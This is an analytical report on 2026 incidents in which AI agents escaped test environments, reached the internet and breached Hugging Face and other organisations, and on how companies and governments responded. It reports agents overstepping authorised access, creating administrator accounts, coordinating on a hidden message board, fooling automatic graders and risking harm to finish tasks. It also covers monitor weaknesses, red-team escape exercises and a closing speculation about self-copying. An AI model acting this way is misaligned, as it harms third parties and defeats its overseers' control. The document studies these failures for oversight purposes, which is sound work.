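Companies usually acted within days of understanding what had happened, and most of the delay came before that. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and it says the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the breaches themselves. Hugging Face did notice that it had been attacked and announced this on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

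The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the news to a publicly available email address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. That rule would have shortened only the part of the delay after OpenAI learned of the access, which was at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the incident. Shortening the earlier part would have required better monitoring. The government may have been slow too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

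The table leaves out many smaller cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the research organisation METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

### Two ways to read a near-miss

People can take a near-miss as a sign that disaster is close or as a sign that their precautions work. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much like the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment,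 people who knew about earlier near-misses made riskier choices with a simulated Mars rover than people who didn't know about them.

Near-misses don't always have this effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took fewer precautions if they saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

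An example with invented numbers shows how much the description matters. Suppose a company thinks its test procedure is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A test can end in three ways.

| Result of one test | If the procedure is sound | If the procedure is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 95% | 50% |
| Narrow escape | 4% | 30% |
| Disaster | 1% | 20% |

Before the first test, the company should put the chance of disaster at 10.5%, the average of 1% for a sound procedure and 20% for a flawed one. The test then ends in a narrow escape. If the company records only "no disaster", its estimate for the next test falls to 9.5%, because a sound procedure avoids disaster more often than a flawed one. If it records a narrow escape, the estimate rises to 17.8%, because narrow escapes are much more common with a flawed procedure. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out most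 of the information.

The experiments tested individuals, who mostly judged imaginary situations. Companies have incident logs and security teams, which might protect them against this mistake, though OpenAI had both before July.

### Which reading prevailed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of a shared service. OpenAI repaired and secured the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet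 again the next day.

Staff seem to have taken the reassuring reading, since they treated each event as a fault to repair and continued. But some of the people in charge were missing facts rather than misjudging them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Dillon and Tinsley's participants, by contrast, had the relevant information and were still reassured by it. OpenAI also had to get the information from the team that saw the problem in May to the people who could stop the tests.

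After July, the alarming interpretation prevailed, at least in what AI companies said. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Ajeya Cotra, another of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot people get.

Anthropic took longer to reach this view. In July, it expressed cautious optimism and considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a mistake had given its models internet access after they had been told they had none. In September, after a closer analysis, it withdrew part of this explanation. It now thought its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems they attacked were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what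 the models said they believed.

The revision had practical consequences because it meant that closing the open internet connection would not be enough. In simulations based on one of the incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time, so even the newer models still needed containment. The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

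Outside investigators can correct a company's interpretation of its own near-miss if they see enough of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but none of the earlier warnings, so OpenAI did not ask them to examine why it had continued despite those warnings. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms. Anthropic says METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters, initially for eight weeks.

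### What changed, and who can undo it

OpenAI stopped the test behind the July attack and locked away the model mainly responsible. It also suspended some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also introduced rules meant to outlast the pause. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

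The 30-minute rule is probably the most direct lesson from the missed warnings. Staff now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop and decided they didn't have one. If the June alert had counted as severe, they could not have called it false, because they had already confirmed the activity. But the rule depends on somebody grading the alert correctly, and on staff not dismissing true alerts to keep a project on schedule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

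Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests and most of the training. It had also added a program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and had asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as checking before each test that internet access is really blocked. Some of its larger efforts cannot count as responses to these incidents, because they began before it had discovered any of the breaches. In the spring, it froze its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 engineers to security and related work. Anthropic was adapting in advance, but it acknowledges that it overlooked tests by outside partners, where the breaches occurred.

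OpenAI also gave up revenue, at least for a time. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This decision was prevention rather than adaptation, because it kept a capability from spreading.

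The companies control all of these decisions and can reverse them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework that sets its own safety requirements. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI could loosen it again within months.

Governments have added few binding rules. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does bind developers of the most advanced AI models, but lawmakers had settled it by April, before any of these incidents became public. The European Union postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August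 2028, through an amending law that entered into force two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Australia has set up a task force to investigate the breaches and is considering new rules.

| Response | Binding? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | No | The company, and most had ended by October |
| New monitoring and shutdown rules at OpenAI | Only on its own staff | OpenAI |
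| Anthropic's conditions for outside testers | On testers who commit to them | Anthropic |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI |
| White House accord | No | Any company, for itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Lawmakers or the courts |

A voluntary measure can still last. Monitoring software that a company has built into its systems costs little to keep, and removing it would look bad after the next incident. A pause is less likely to last because every week of it is expensive. OpenAI says its response brought significant costs and delays to its research. If a competitor kept training during that time, OpenAI would have a stronger reason to shorten its next pause.

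### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, weeks after OpenAI's summer measures, one of the company's research models gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error and reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

The measures meant to contain models had failed at least once. In August, OpenAI had described network controls designed so that one compromised system could not, by itself, open a way to the internet. A single configuration error, though not quite the same as a compromised system, was apparently enough to open one, either because the new controls had a gap or because they did not yet cover that part of the network. OpenAI had acknowledged that some of its systems still needed upgrades.

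The measures for noticing and stopping a problem seem to have worked better. OpenAI made its main efforts to contain the agents on 20 July, 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access that it has dated, on 26 May. In September, it paused on the same day as the incident. That is a large improvement, but it rests on one case, and the September incident was much smaller. After the publicity in July, staff would also have been alert even without new rules.

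The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's account of the pause. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. They escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws, some of them previously unknown. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

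So two months after the July attack, agents could still get out when someone told them to try. A company is better off learning this from its own exercise than from another company's incident report, and the exercise is a good example of trial and error with small errors. But OpenAI's statement does not rule out an escape route that takes some effort, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face put in a great deal of effort.

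On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The number of known incidents is a poor guide to whether things are getting better, because improved monitoring may raise it even while the actual number falls. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity took place before the summer and was found only because the company looked for it. Better measures are the time between an incident and its discovery, and the share of incidents that the company finds before the victim does.

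Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On that view, companies also have to change how models behave when they can't solve a task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from a group that none of its models had ever solved. It has begun to reward models for stopping or asking for help in such cases. OpenAI won't know whether this training works on the next generation of models until they are in use.

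### Why people could still respond

The responses in July were possible only because staff had access to the machines. On 20 July, according to OpenAI, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had shut down nearly all work involving that family of models. The agents had gained a great deal of control over parts of OpenAI's network, but the company could still switch them off and rebuild what they had damaged.

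The agents also made little effort to prevent this. They were trying to do well in a test. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to fool the automatic graders. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Anthropic's models each worked alone, and Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

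All four conditions for adaptation therefore held throughout, and the delays did not take away people's power to act. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the incidents were deviations or, at worst, bounded losses of control. They provide mixed evidence about how companies and governments adapt while they remain in control, but no evidence that people could recover from a takeover, because nobody in 2026 had to take back power from a system that could keep it.

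The delays would matter more with a system that was trying to keep its access. OpenAI's agents were active in its network, on and off, for about two months before the company understood what they were doing. Such a system could have used that time to copy itself elsewhere.
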